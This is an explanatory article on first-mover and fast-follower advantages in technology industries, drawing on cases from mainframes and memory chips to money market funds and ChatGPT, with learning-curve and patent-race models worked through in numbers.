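# First-Mover Advantage and Fast-Follower Success in Technology Industries

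## What it means to be first, to follow and to keep a lead

A first-mover advantage is what a firm gains from entering a new market early. Lieberman and Montgomery define it this way in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) and add that the gain may appear as profit, market share or survival. A firm using the competing strategy, fast following, lets another firm take the first risks, watches how customers respond, then enters with a product that is better, cheaper or easier to buy. Amazon pioneered internet retailing and still dominates it, while Google entered internet search several years after the first search engines and took most of the market.

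Researchers have argued for about forty years over whether it is better to enter a market first or to follow. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "first" to mean different things.

### The roles a firm can play

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) splits "first" into several roles. An inventor develops patents or important technologies for a new kind of product, and one product may have many inventors. The product pioneer is the first to build a working model, whether or not anyone sells it. The market pioneer is the first to sell in the new category, and this is what most writers mean by a first mover. The early leader has the largest market share when the category starts to grow quickly. A fast follower, in Lieberman and Montgomery's account, enters after the pioneer has shown that a market exists but before the pioneer has had time to expand and secure its position.

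Golder and Tellis illustrate the roles with mainframe computers, the room-sized machines of the 1950s. Many groups worked on electronic computing during the Second World War, so the category has many inventors. The product pioneer was the University of Pennsylvania, where a team under John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert built ENIAC for the army's ballistics laboratory. Mauchly and Eckert then started a company, which Remington Rand, a maker of office machines, bought in 1950. Remington Rand became the market pioneer with a sale to the Census Bureau, which signed the contract for its first Univac on March 31, 1951, according to the bureau's *UNIVAC I*. IBM entered the market in 1953 and, by Golder and Tellis's account, dominated it by 1955.

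That last date needs qualifying, because IBM's dominance among the largest computers then still rested partly on unfilled orders. Time's *The Brain Builders*, an article from the mid-1950s, reported 26 large Univacs in use and 11 on order, against orders for 129 large machines at IBM. Most of the IBM orders were for models bigger and faster than the one it was then selling. More than 75 customers already had IBM's smaller computer, the 650, by the middle of 1955, according to Guinness World Records' *First electronic computer to ship 1,000 units*, and by April 1956 IBM had delivered 212 and held orders for another 873. The company had expected to sell 50 at most. By the end of the decade it had over 60 percent of the whole computer market, the historian Jeffrey Yost writes in Minnesota Computing History's *IBM in the Computer Era*.

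IBM was therefore both a fast follower and the early leader, though it was not much of a latecomer to the technology. Yost points out that IBM had invested heavily in electronics research since the 1940s, and that its profits from punched-card tabulating machines let it choose when to enter the computer market. Its tabulating customers went on to buy its computers. The website History of Computer Communications explains that the 650 suited firms that did not want to move straight from punched cards to a giant machine. The 650 cost $150,000, while a Univac cost over $1 million.

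### A lead in time and a lead in performance

Remington Rand had a lead in time because it sold a computer about two years before IBM delivered one. A lead in performance is the gap between what two firms' products can do at a given moment, and the firm that is ahead in time can be behind in performance. IBM's first electronic computer, the 701, was faster at arithmetic than Remington Rand's Univac I when it arrived. History of Computer Communications reproduces timings that show the 701 adding about 12 times as fast, multiplying nearly five times as fast and dividing more than eight times as fast.

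Catch-up time links the two. It is how long a follower takes to reach a level of performance after the leader has reached it. For arithmetic speed in mainframes, it was at most about two years, because the 701 was much faster than the Univac.

Which firm is ahead depends on what one measures. Arithmetic was a small part of an early computer's work, and one estimate in the same history is that reading cards and printing took nine-tenths of the time. A firm could have much faster adding circuits than its rivals and hardly shorten the customer's working day. The same problem arises wherever people rank products by a single test score.

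### Market share, profit and survival

Even when researchers agree on who was first, they still need a way to tell whether being first was an advantage. They have used three measures.

Market share is the easiest measure of success to observe, which is why most studies use it. It overstates a pioneer's early success, however, because a firm alone in its market has all of the share. Owners presumably care about profit, but firms seldom publish it for individual products. Survival is hard to define. Golder and Tellis count a pioneer as having failed once sales under its original brand name end in that category. By that rule, a start-up sold at a high price has failed if the buyer later retires the name, even if its founders had always planned to sell.

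A pioneer's market share and profits do not always match. Remington Rand sold 46 of the original Univac, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*, and lost the market to IBM, but Yost calls the machine a modest financial success. In colour television, RCA was the market pioneer in 1954 and its brand still had the highest share decades later, but General Electric, by then the owner, sold the business because it did not earn enough. A pioneer may even benefit from deliberately letting its share fall if the money needed to defend its position would earn more elsewhere.

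Which company counts as the leader also depends on the date of measurement. Golder and Tellis used 1990 market shares and listed IBM as the leader in personal computers, but IBM sold that business to Lenovo in 2005.

### How wide is the market?

Personal computers also show that which company counts as first depends on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis name MITS as the first, though Apple has often been given the credit. MITS was a small company that began selling the Altair 8800, a computer that hobbyists could assemble from a kit, in 1975. Apple and dozens of other companies came later. The Apple II appeared in 1977, and IBM followed in 1981.

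MITS was first only under some definitions of the market. The Kenbak-1, a complete machine for curious beginners, went on sale four years before the Altair, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Was The First PC?*. The French Micral, a ready-built computer with an Intel microprocessor, could also be considered first. If the market began with machines that ordinary people could use, the pioneer was Apple. If the market is computers that run the same software as the IBM PC, the pioneer was IBM, and Compaq and Dell were followers. Each of these markets is reasonable to study, and each gives a different winner and a different lesson about going first.

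Sources also disagree about who was first in mainframes. The Census Bureau's *1960 UNIVAC* calls the Univac the world's first commercial computer, but the Computer History Museum thinks the first was probably Britain's Ferranti Mark I, which Ferranti sold to Manchester University. According to the museum's *Ferranti Computers*, Ferranti delivered only about nine machines of this type between 1951 and 1957, so counting Ferranti as the pioneer would make the record of first movers look even worse.

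Golder and Tellis define a category as a group of products that customers treat as close substitutes. They warn against defining categories too narrowly, because if every sub-category counts as a market, its leader can nearly always be called its pioneer, and no evidence could show that pioneers lose. Lieberman and Montgomery agree that a rule is needed but think that Golder and Tellis sometimes define categories too broadly, notably in the case of Xerox and copying machines.

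A market can also be new when a product already sold in one country enters another, or when a new generation of a technology arrives. In memory chips and game consoles, for example, firms race to be first with each generation. After becoming the leader in memory chips, Samsung tried to enter every new generation before its rivals and charged high prices until they arrived.

### What keeps a lead or ends it

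A handful of further terms describe why some leads last.

Appropriability is how well an innovator can keep others from copying its innovation and taking the profit. It was low for the IBM PC, because other firms could reproduce the design. Yost names the clone makers, Microsoft and Intel as the main beneficiaries of the market's growth. Complementary assets are what a product needs besides its core technology to sell, such as distribution, manufacturing or service. IBM's ties to its tabulating customers were one such asset. A dominant design is the form of a product that most makers and buyers settle on, and a follower that waits for it can skip the experiments that came before it.

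A switching cost is what a buyer loses in money, time or learning by changing supplier. When computers arrived, a firm that had filled a room with punched-card equipment and trained its staff to run it faced a large switching cost. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Multihoming means using several competing products at once, such as two messaging apps on one phone. When multihoming takes little money or effort, people can try a newcomer's service without leaving their old one.

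Survivorship bias is the error that comes from leaving failed firms out of the data. A database of companies still in business would include Apple but not MITS, so anyone relying on it could easily conclude that Apple came first and that being first leads to success.

### The same terms applied to ChatGPT

Chatbots existed long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA was exchanging typed remarks with people at MIT in 1966. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had published in 2017. Google also demonstrated its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but did not put it on general release at the time.

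OpenAI was most clearly an early leader, because ChatGPT had the most users when the category began to grow quickly. Whether OpenAI was also the market pioneer depends, again, on how broadly the market is defined. Companies had already been selling chatbots for years, but OpenAI has a fair claim to have been first, or close to it, in general-purpose assistants built on large language models.

In AI, a frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a follower learn from a leader's model without access to its parameters.

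### How the question arose

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the standard advice on a new product was to be first, and few people in business questioned it, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Business schools taught students, and consultants told clients, that the pioneer would build market share and lock in its customers while everyone else spent years trying to catch up.

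Marvin Lieberman, a young industrial economist at Stanford, and David Montgomery, an established specialist in quantitative marketing there, began arguing about "first-mover advantage" over lunch in the summer of 1986. Both of their fields used the term freely, but the two found that they meant quite different things by it. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) recall in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* that they wondered whether the difference came only from their separate training or whether scholars in general did not agree.

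*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the existing research, without adding new data, to clarify what the advantage was supposed to be and where it came from. It sorted the theories into mechanisms that could help a pioneer and mechanisms that could help later entrants. It also criticised the evidence. Samples of "pioneers" included many firms that had entered after the real pioneer failed, and researchers commonly took a large market share as proof that going first had worked, though few had looked at profits.

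Other scholars have cited the review more than 6,500 times, and it prompted much of the later research. Lieberman himself never published an empirical study of the question. His one attempt was a working paper on whether the rush to be first had helped the internet companies of the 1990s, and he abandoned it because of the problems he and Montgomery had listed in 1988. He asked whether two firms that entered two days apart both belonged in the sample of first movers.

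## The view that being first brings a lasting advantage

The argument for going first is that a firm can build advantages while it has a market to itself. It can lower its costs through practice, buy things that will later be scarce, and become the brand that customers know. A later entrant has to pay more for the same things or do without them. Lieberman and Montgomery advise being suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism. They recognise four: technology the pioneer can keep to itself, resources it can take before others do, switching costs, and network effects, which matter most for products such as social networks. They argue that a pioneer is unlikely to benefit from being first in a new market that has none of these.

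### Costs that fall with practice

The idea that practice lowers costs in a predictable way comes from aircraft factories. Everyone knows that people get better at a job by repeating it. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964) told business readers that a whole workforce also improves, and often so regularly that managers can forecast it. The usual formula is

c(n) = c(1) · n^(−b)

where c(1) is the cost of the first unit, c(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Each time total output doubles, cost falls by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, then b is about 0.32, and a product whose first unit costs $100 will cost $80 at the second unit, $64 at the fourth and about $51 at the eighth.

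Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20 percent, and a pioneer has made 4,000 units while its rival has made 1,000. The pioneer is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the rival's. If the rival's next unit costs $100, the pioneer's costs $64. The pioneer can sell at $90 and make $26 on each unit, while the rival loses $10 on each unit if it matches that price.

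A head start of this kind fades if the two firms then sell equal amounts, because the cost gap depends on the ratio of their total outputs. After each makes another 3,000 units, the totals are 7,000 and 4,000, and the pioneer's cost is 84 percent of the rival's, up from 64 percent. Once each has made 20,000 units beyond its starting total, the figure is 96 percent. To stay at 64 percent, the pioneer must keep outselling the rival four to one. Believers in the learning curve think it often can, because lower costs allow lower prices, which bring more sales, which reduce costs further.

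The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, made this the basis of a general theory of strategy. It called the pattern an experience curve and applied it to all of a product's costs, whereas the aircraft makers had mostly looked at labour. Economists usually assumed that unit costs stop falling once a firm reaches a certain size, so that a fairly small competitor can produce about as cheaply as a large one. BCG's *The Experience Curve*, published in 1973, rejected both ideas. If costs keep falling with experience, the firm with the largest market share, which gains experience fastest, ends up with the lowest costs, so it makes sense to pay for share early. The consultants did not think costs fell automatically, though, because they had seen costs fail to decline as expected where a firm demanded such high returns that it held back investment.

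Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, modeled how an industry develops when each firm's unit cost depends on its accumulated volume. Early entrants gain protection in such an industry because a newcomer starts with higher costs and has to sell at prices set by more experienced firms. Spence compared firms that fix their output plans at the start with firms that watch one another's progress and adjust. In the second case, the first firm has another reason to produce heavily early on, because a rival that sees a low-cost leader may decide to make less or stay out. All of this assumes that the leader's learning stays inside the firm. Spence also examined what happens when some of it reaches rivals, and the leader's protection weakens as they learn more from it.

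Learning can keep newcomers out even where no firm is large enough to influence the price. Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy (1996), in *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry*, analyse a market that any firm may enter or leave. If each extra unit a firm produces in a given period costs more than the last, no firm can profitably enter after the industry starts. Mature firms then earn a return on what they have learned, though some experienced firms may have to leave. Even with later entrants kept out, firms' profits over the whole life of the industry are zero, because the later returns only make up for what they lost while learning.

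### How much chipmakers learn, and from whom

Memory chips are a good test of the theory because the effect of learning is easy to see. When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 90 percent of the chips may be faulty. With experience, the figure can fall below 10 percent. A factory that goes from one good chip in ten to nine in ten cuts its cost per good chip to a ninth, even if it spends as much on processing as before.

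For years people in the semiconductor industry said that costs fell 28 percent with every doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced the figure through a chain of government reports to an investment bank's 1976 newsletter. The figure was the rate at which average prices had fallen as output grew between 1964 and 1975. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, because they also fall when new competitors arrive and profit margins shrink.

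Irwin and Klenow used much better data, covering seven generations of DRAM, the chips used as a computer's working memory, from 1974 to 1992. They had average prices and the quarterly shipments of 32 firms but no cost figures, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price, the firm's market share and an estimate of how strongly buyers react to price. On average, costs fell about 20 percent with each doubling of experience, though their main estimates for individual products ranged from 10 to 27 percent.

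They also measured how much firms learned from each other. One more chip from a firm's own factory taught it about three times as much as one more chip from a rival's, and it hardly mattered whether the rival was in the same country. In a simplified form of their measure,

experience = own total output + 0.3 × everyone else's total output

If the pioneer has made 4,000 units and the follower 1,000, as in the earlier example, and there are no other producers, the pioneer now has 4,300 units' worth of experience and the follower 2,200. The pioneer's cost is then 81 percent of the follower's instead of 64 percent. If other firms have made another 10,000 units between them, it is 90 percent, and a follower with cheaper capital or a better design could make up the remaining gap of about 10 percent.

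In the actual chip industry, the rest of the world had typically produced more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so firms gained more experience in total from others' production than from their own. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread between firms. Some of it may have moved through joint ventures, hiring or deals between engineers, in which the receiving firm gave something in return. Similarly, Lieberman and Montgomery report that late entrants got into 39 chemical industries with strong learning curves because process technology had spread.

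Experience making one generation of memory chip usually did little to lower the cost of making the next. It made an economically significant difference in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M chips. (The numbers refer to how much a chip can store.) When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms without earlier experience entered and five firms left. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so a pioneer that relied on its production experience had to rebuild its advantage every few years.

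Later research suggests that a firm making many related products can keep a production lead for longer than the DRAM results imply. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power, and found that learning consistently carried over between generations. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used data from 2004 to 2019 on foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. They estimate a learning rate of around 22 percent, close to the older figure, and find that experience with one manufacturing technology also lowers a foundry's costs in others. But they also find strong learning across borders, which suggests that competitors will still learn a good deal from the leading firm.

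### How Samsung stayed ahead in memory chips

*Creating First-Mover Advantages* (Shin and Jang, 2005) reports that Samsung had held the technological lead in DRAM since 1992 and strengthened it over the following years. The lead lasted at least 13 years, far longer than one product cycle, even though Irwin and Klenow found that most production experience in the industry lost its value with each new generation.

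The explanation is largely that Samsung could charge high prices for each new chip until its rivals arrived. Under Irwin and Klenow's pricing formula, with their central estimate of buyers' sensitivity to price, a firm alone in the market would charge 2.25 times its cost, and a firm with a fifth of the market would charge about 1.13 times. (Cost here means current cost minus the value of what the firm learns by producing, so a firm may at first sell a chip for less than it currently costs to make.) As many as 20 competitors might eventually make the same chip, so most of the high margins came early.

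Samsung used its early profits from each generation of chips to be first with the next, according to Lieberman and Montgomery, who draw on Shin and Jang's research. Those profits could therefore help with the next generation even when production experience did not carry over. A competitor that arrived a year or two later could learn much of what Samsung knew about making the current chip, but prices would already be falling, leaving it less to spend on the next one.

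Samsung was not the first company to make memory chips. It made five of the seven generations in Irwin and Klenow's data, while Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments made all seven. It also needed a great deal of money from outside its chip business to build the skills that later made it a pioneer. Chipmakers in other countries also had help, and Goldberg and colleagues find no domestic chip industry outside the United States that developed without substantial foreign technology.

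Samsung's good engineers let it enter early, early entry brought high profits, and the profits paid for more good engineers, so it is hard to say how much Samsung gained from timing alone. A firm that rushed out a new chip without the same skills would not have earned the same return. Still, the case is strong evidence that being first can help a capable firm stay capable, and that the benefit can grow over several generations of chips.

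### Taking scarce things first

A pioneer can also buy assets that later entrants will need, such as mineral deposits, well-placed sites or a supplier's output for years ahead. This gives it an advantage only if it pays less than the assets will be worth once the market grows. That happens only if the seller thinks the growth is less likely than the pioneer does, because a seller who expects the growth will raise the price and keep the gain.

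Suppose a roadside field is worth $200,000 as farmland, and a firm planning a chain of charging stations believes there is a one in four chance that electric cars will catch on and make the site worth $1 million. The field is then worth $400,000 on average to the firm, so $200,000 is a good price. If electric cars do catch on, a follower has to pay $1 million or settle for a worse site. But a farmer who shared the firm's view would have asked for $400,000. At that price, the firm would still own the better site if the market grew, but it would gain nothing on average from buying early.

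Survivorship bias can make such purchases look safer than they are, because the firms that bought sites for markets that never appeared are easy to forget.

A pioneer can sometimes keep rivals out even when it pays full price for what it buys, because the market may have room for only one firm. If shoppers in a small town spend $10 million a year at discount stores, and a store needs $6 million in sales to cover its costs, the first store makes money. If a second store opens and takes half the trade, each has $5 million in sales and both lose money, so a sensible competitor stays away even if the land next door is cheap. The same reasoning can apply to a factory big enough to supply all expected demand, provided that rivals believe the owner will keep it running if they enter.

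A pioneer that contracts for most of a supplier's capacity before others see the need can leave them short of supply. AI developers' long contracts for computing power might have this effect. The advantage lasts until suppliers add capacity or a follower finds a substitute. A large advance order may encourage suppliers to expand, which helps later entrants.

Taking scarce assets first probably has the weakest record of the mechanisms in this section. Lieberman, who helped establish it as a source of first-mover advantage, writes in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2026) that it is appealing in theory but seldom gives a large advantage in practice. The possible exception is a place in customers' minds, which Lieberman and Montgomery think may be the most important thing for a pioneer to occupy.

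### Customers who already have something that works

The economist Richard Schmalensee explained in 1982 why careful buyers might prefer a pioneer even when a later product is just as good. His article, *Product Differentiation Advantages of Pioneering Brands*, deals with goods that people have to use to find out whether the goods work. The first brand that performs well becomes the standard for judging later ones, and a buyer who is already satisfied has little to gain by trying another.

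Suppose a stain remover is worth $5 to a household if it works and nothing if it does not, and people think any new brand has an 80% chance of working. The first brand costs $3. Households expect $4 of benefit from it, and their only alternative is to live with the stain, so they try it and find that it works. A second brand then arrives, equally effective and also priced at $3. Households can now have a certain gain of $2 from the first brand or an expected gain of $1 from the second, so they stay with the first. For a single purchase, the second brand would have to cut its price to $2 to be equally attractive.

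The newcomer gains little if the household also considers future purchases. A household that tries the second brand and likes it has found another product as good as the one it had, at the same price. It benefits from the trial only if the new brand will stay cheaper or turns out to be better. The argument is strong because it doesn't assume that buyers are loyal or lazy, but it does depend on trial being costly. Free samples, refunds and trustworthy reviews all help a follower, and a pioneer whose product fails gets no protection.

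Switching costs add to the discount that a follower has to offer, and sellers can create them deliberately, as airlines do with frequent-flyer programmes.

Schmalensee assumed that people know what they want and are unsure only whether a product will provide it. Gregory Carpenter and Kent Nakamoto, marketing professors at UCLA, doubted this. In the mid-1980s they were puzzled that pioneers often kept a larger market share than later brands even when nothing stopped competitors from entering. They thought it unlikely that so many pioneers had guessed the ideal product at the first attempt, and wondered whether the pioneer's product had taught people what the ideal was.

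Carpenter and Nakamoto (1994), in *Reflections on "Consumer Preference Formation and Pioneering Advantage"*, look back on how they developed this idea. People who encounter a new kind of product have no settled view of which features matter. They try what is on sale, and if it satisfies them, they conclude that its mix of features is a good one. The pioneer also comes to stand for the whole category. Jeep, for example, gave many buyers their idea of what a sport-utility vehicle should be, and its name became inseparable from the type.

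A follower that makes something very different from the pioneer's product moves away from what most people have learned to like. If it copies the pioneer closely, it suffers when buyers compare the two. Carpenter and Nakamoto argue that growing similarity can even raise people's preference for the pioneer and lower it for the follower, whereas ordinary reasoning about competition suggests that a close copy would take the most customers.

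All four reviewers of the first version of their paper declined to recommend it, and the two researchers replaced one of the experiments before the *Journal of Marketing Research* published it in 1989. Lieberman and Montgomery credit the paper's controlled experiments with showing that consumers can come to prefer a pioneer. They also cite later experiments and surveys in which people recalled pioneers more readily or viewed them more warmly.

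Experiments can make a first product seem more important than it would be in a busy shop, so evidence from real markets is valuable. One study looked at discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway. The first chains kept an advantage with shoppers even though the stores had become very similar by the researchers' measurements. Lieberman and Montgomery describe another study, in which food buyers in China strongly preferred the pioneering brand and considered it authentic. Counterfeits may partly explain this preference, since trusting the original is sensible where fakes are common.

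Carpenter and Nakamoto argue that the first firm can shape what people want more easily because tastes are still fluid when it arrives, but it can fail, leaving a later entrant to shape them and take the benefit. Success can also limit what buyers will accept from the pioneer. When 7UP, known for a clear and refreshing drink, launched a brown cinnamon-and-ginger version called 7UP Gold, people saw it as inconsistent with the brand. A pioneer that has defined the ideal product is in a poor position if a competitor persuades buyers to want something else.

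### Money market funds

If pioneers' advantage came mainly from secret technology or scarce inputs, it should disappear in a business that anyone can copy. Richard Makadok tested this in 1998 with money market funds, which pool savers' cash and lend it for short periods to governments, banks and large companies. A competitor can offer nearly the same fund without a patent, factory or special location.

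The first funds to enter still had the largest market shares. Lieberman and Montgomery report that, in the study, the first entrant had an average share of 29.2 percent, the second 19.2 percent and the third 5.7 percent, and that each later entrant had a smaller share than the one before. They describe the advantage as moderately sustainable.

Production experience and scarce resources can explain little of this. Savers' behaviour is a more likely reason. Someone content with an existing account gains very little by moving to a near-identical fund, much like Schmalensee's satisfied buyer. But the companies that launched funds first may also have had the most customers and the best sales staff, and market shares alone are not enough to separate those strengths from the effect of timing or to show which funds made the most money.

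In these figures, market share drops most between the second and third entrants. The first fund had about one and a half times the share of the second, and the second had more than three times the share of the third. In this market, at least, a fast follower gave up some share by entering second and far more by entering third.

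## The view that followers usually do better

A firm that enters a market second usually gives up some share, as the later money market funds did, but it saves money because the pioneer has already paid to find out whether the product works, whether people want it and how to explain it to them. Lieberman and Montgomery think the benefits of following often outweigh those of pioneering, and that pioneering is a poor choice in many markets.

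### What it costs to copy

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, led the first attempt to measure the cost of imitation. His team collected figures on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, a legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long. The costs run from applied research to building a plant and launching the product, and include inventing around a patent.

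At those averages, a pioneer that took five years to develop a product would have three and a half years before an imitation arrived, if a competitor started work the day the product went on sale. The competitor is unlikely to lack information, though. Lieberman and Montgomery cite later work by Mansfield, which found that details of new products and processes tended to leak within a year of the product's introduction.

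Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original. One product in seven was no cheaper to imitate than to invent, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that patents did not disclose.

Patents gave limited protection. Competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, but by about 30 percent for prescription drugs, where a competitor could otherwise work out the composition fairly cheaply. For two products without patents, a patent would have made imitation easier by forcing the innovator to disclose what it was keeping secret. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, adds that, outside the drug industry, firms would have introduced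 more than three-quarters of their patented products without a patent. They evidently expected to make enough money before imitators arrived, so cheap imitation alone does not prove that pioneering is a mistake.

The 65 percent figure compares the cost of imitating a product with the cost of developing it, but leaves out what the pioneer spends on products that fail. If a new product costs $10 million to develop and one in four succeeds, the pioneer spends an average of $40 million per success, while a follower that copies only the successes spends $6.5 million on each. A real follower cannot wait until success is certain, but even a rough idea of which products are selling saves it a lot of money.

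Followers have also become much quicker to enter new markets. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. At the turn of the twentieth century, competitors took an average of almost 33 years to begin entering the market after a product was introduced. For products introduced between 1967 and 1986, they took 3.4 years. Agarwal and Gort think this happened mainly because knowledge and skills now move more easily between firms, which has reduced the pioneer's cost advantage, and partly because markets grew.

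A pioneer that has 3.4 years before a rival enters has far less time to gain production experience than one that has 33 years. But entering a market is easier than overtaking its leader. Lieberman and Montgomery describe another study in which followers entered newer product categories faster than they entered older ones, but did not fully cancel the pioneer's advantage.

### Waiting for the design to settle

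A follower that waits for the dominant design can avoid mistakes like the one CBS made in colour television. CBS's system could not receive black-and-white programmes, and existing black-and-white sets could not receive its colour broadcasts. It failed largely for that reason. Colour television did not take off until RCA, which counts as the pioneer only if CBS is excluded, introduced a compatible system.

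A pioneer can also get the design right but launch before the technologies its product depends on are ready. Machines that print circuits onto chips need masks, which carry the pattern, and light-sensitive coatings. Lieberman and Montgomery report that firms introducing a new generation of these machines did badly when other companies were still having trouble with the masks and coatings.

Followers can wait too long. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) cites a study of French industrial goods in which the third and fourth entrants did better than both earlier and later ones. But in money market funds, the third entrant did much worse than the second. A plausible explanation is that designing a money market fund took little experimentation, so later entrants had less to learn from earlier ones.

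If following is more profitable than leading, every firm would rather another went first, a situation economists call a war of attrition. Standard models of two firms considering a new market instead predict a rush to enter, because the leader collects monopoly profits until the follower arrives. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* shows that this prediction depends on the firms having the same entry costs, which is doubtful if imitators usually pay less. In the model in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant* (Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee, 2022), firms fear that a rival will enter first but can also learn by watching it. The advantage initially lies with the first mover and later shifts to the second.

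### Creating a market and scaling it up

The business scholars Constantinos Markides and Paul Geroski argued in 2005 that creating a market takes different skills from scaling it up. To create one, a firm has to try unfamiliar ideas with little evidence and drop most of them. To scale one up, it needs factories, distribution, a sales force and usually a name that cautious buyers trust. Large established companies are often good at scaling up and bad at radical innovation, so the usual advice to them is to let others open the market, then enter just before it starts to grow quickly.

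Lieberman and Montgomery largely agree that followers usually do better. An established firm that commits its brand and sales force to an uncertain product risks damaging assets it took years to build. If it waits, it can apply the same assets to a product that people clearly want, as IBM roughly did in computers. Going first makes more sense when the new market is only the next generation of a product the firm already makes, because there is less uncertainty and the firm's existing assets are useful from the start. For this reason, Samsung was sensible to go first with each new memory chip.

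Fast following takes early investment too. A firm can recognise a good idea and use it quickly only if it has people who already understand the technology. Management researchers call this ability absorptive capacity. IBM's electronics research gave it this ability in computers. A company that starts hiring engineers only after the pioneer's sales take off may enter the market after the pioneer has secured its position or several other followers have arrived.

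A start-up has fewer assets to protect and fewer to use, so pioneering often suits it better. Its founders may do well even if it never becomes large, because an established follower may buy the company for its technology and skills.

### Why leaders are slow to respond

Followers benefit because pioneers often react slowly, for reasons that Lieberman and Montgomery call "incumbent inertia". A pioneer has money tied up in plants that make its existing product, and an improved version would take sales from that product. Its organisation may also be too inflexible to change how it works. The threat is easy to dismiss because a replacement may look inferior at first and often appears while sales of the old product are still growing.

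American Viscose, a rayon maker, did not see that polyester could replace its product. Transitron, which made semiconductors from germanium, paid too little attention to silicon. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines but fell behind once banks wanted computer systems that could transfer funds electronically. Digital Equipment Corporation was a very successful pioneer of minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, but it failed dramatically when personal computers disrupted its market.

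A leader's decision to delay may be sound even if it looks like a blunder in hindsight, because a new product is worth less to a firm that already earns a good profit from the old one.

### Who has more reason to invest in the next technology?

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from innovating than a newcomer does. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains that the monopolist gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one, while a newcomer has no old profit to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect. Arrow assumed that the monopolist faced no threat from rival inventors. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate if a rival might get the invention instead.

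Suppose an incumbent is the only seller of a product, and both it and a challenger can try to patent a better one. The table gives each firm's total future profit, in millions of dollars, before research costs.

| Outcome | Incumbent's profit | Challenger's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody invents the new product | 60 | 0 |
| The incumbent patents it | 100 | 0 |
| The challenger patents it | 20 | 55 |

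In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the firm that spends the most on research is certain to win the patent, much as the highest bidder wins an auction. The incumbent earns $100 million if it wins and $20 million if it loses, so winning is worth $80 million to it, but only $55 million to the challenger. The incumbent can spend slightly more than $55 million, keep its monopoly and finish with nearly $45 million, more than the $20 million it would have after losing.

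The incumbent outbids the challenger because competition reduces total profit. A monopolist earns $100 million from this market, while two competing firms earn $75 million between them. The incumbent is therefore willing to spend $25 million more than the challenger.

Jennifer Reinganum changed the assumption about certainty. In Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983), spending on research raises a firm's chance of making the discovery but does not guarantee it. The incumbent now has to consider that nobody may invent the new product for some time, in which case it continues to earn its old profit. If q is the probability that the challenger will get the patent when the incumbent does not, a simplified version of the reasoning gives

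incumbent's gain from inventing = 100 − [60(1 − q) + 20q] = 40 + 40q

The challenger's gain is still 55, because it earns nothing unless it invents. If the challenger has little chance of success, the incumbent's gain is close to 40, so the challenger has more reason to invest. The two gains are equal when q is 0.375. Above that, the incumbent has more reason to invest, and its gain approaches 80, as in the auction, as q approaches 1. With the same profits, either firm can have more reason to invest, depending on how likely the incumbent thinks the challenger is to succeed.

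Followers have the clearest advantage when the new product makes the old one worthless. The last row of the table then becomes 0 for the incumbent and 100 for the challenger. In the auction, both firms would be willing to spend 100, so neither has an advantage. Under uncertainty, the incumbent's gain is 40 + 60q, which is less than the challenger's 100 unless the challenger is certain to succeed. Reinganum proved that an incumbent invests less in this case, and she argued that the result extends to some less dramatic inventions. But Gilbert notes that the incumbent may invest at more than twice the challenger's rate if the old product remains a close enough substitute for the new one.

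Both models leave out the possibility that the winner sells the patent. Salant (1982) raised this objection to Gilbert and Newbery's result in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. In the example, a challenger with the patent could sell it to the incumbent for anything between $55 million and $80 million and leave both better off. If such deals are possible, Salant argued, a challenger that is better at research than the incumbent always wins the race, so the monopoly may survive but the challenger collects much of the reward.

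*Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) considers a monopolist that faces no threat from a rival inventor. The monopolist can have a stronger incentive than a competitor to add a new product if the product suits different tastes, but not if it is simply of higher quality than the old one.

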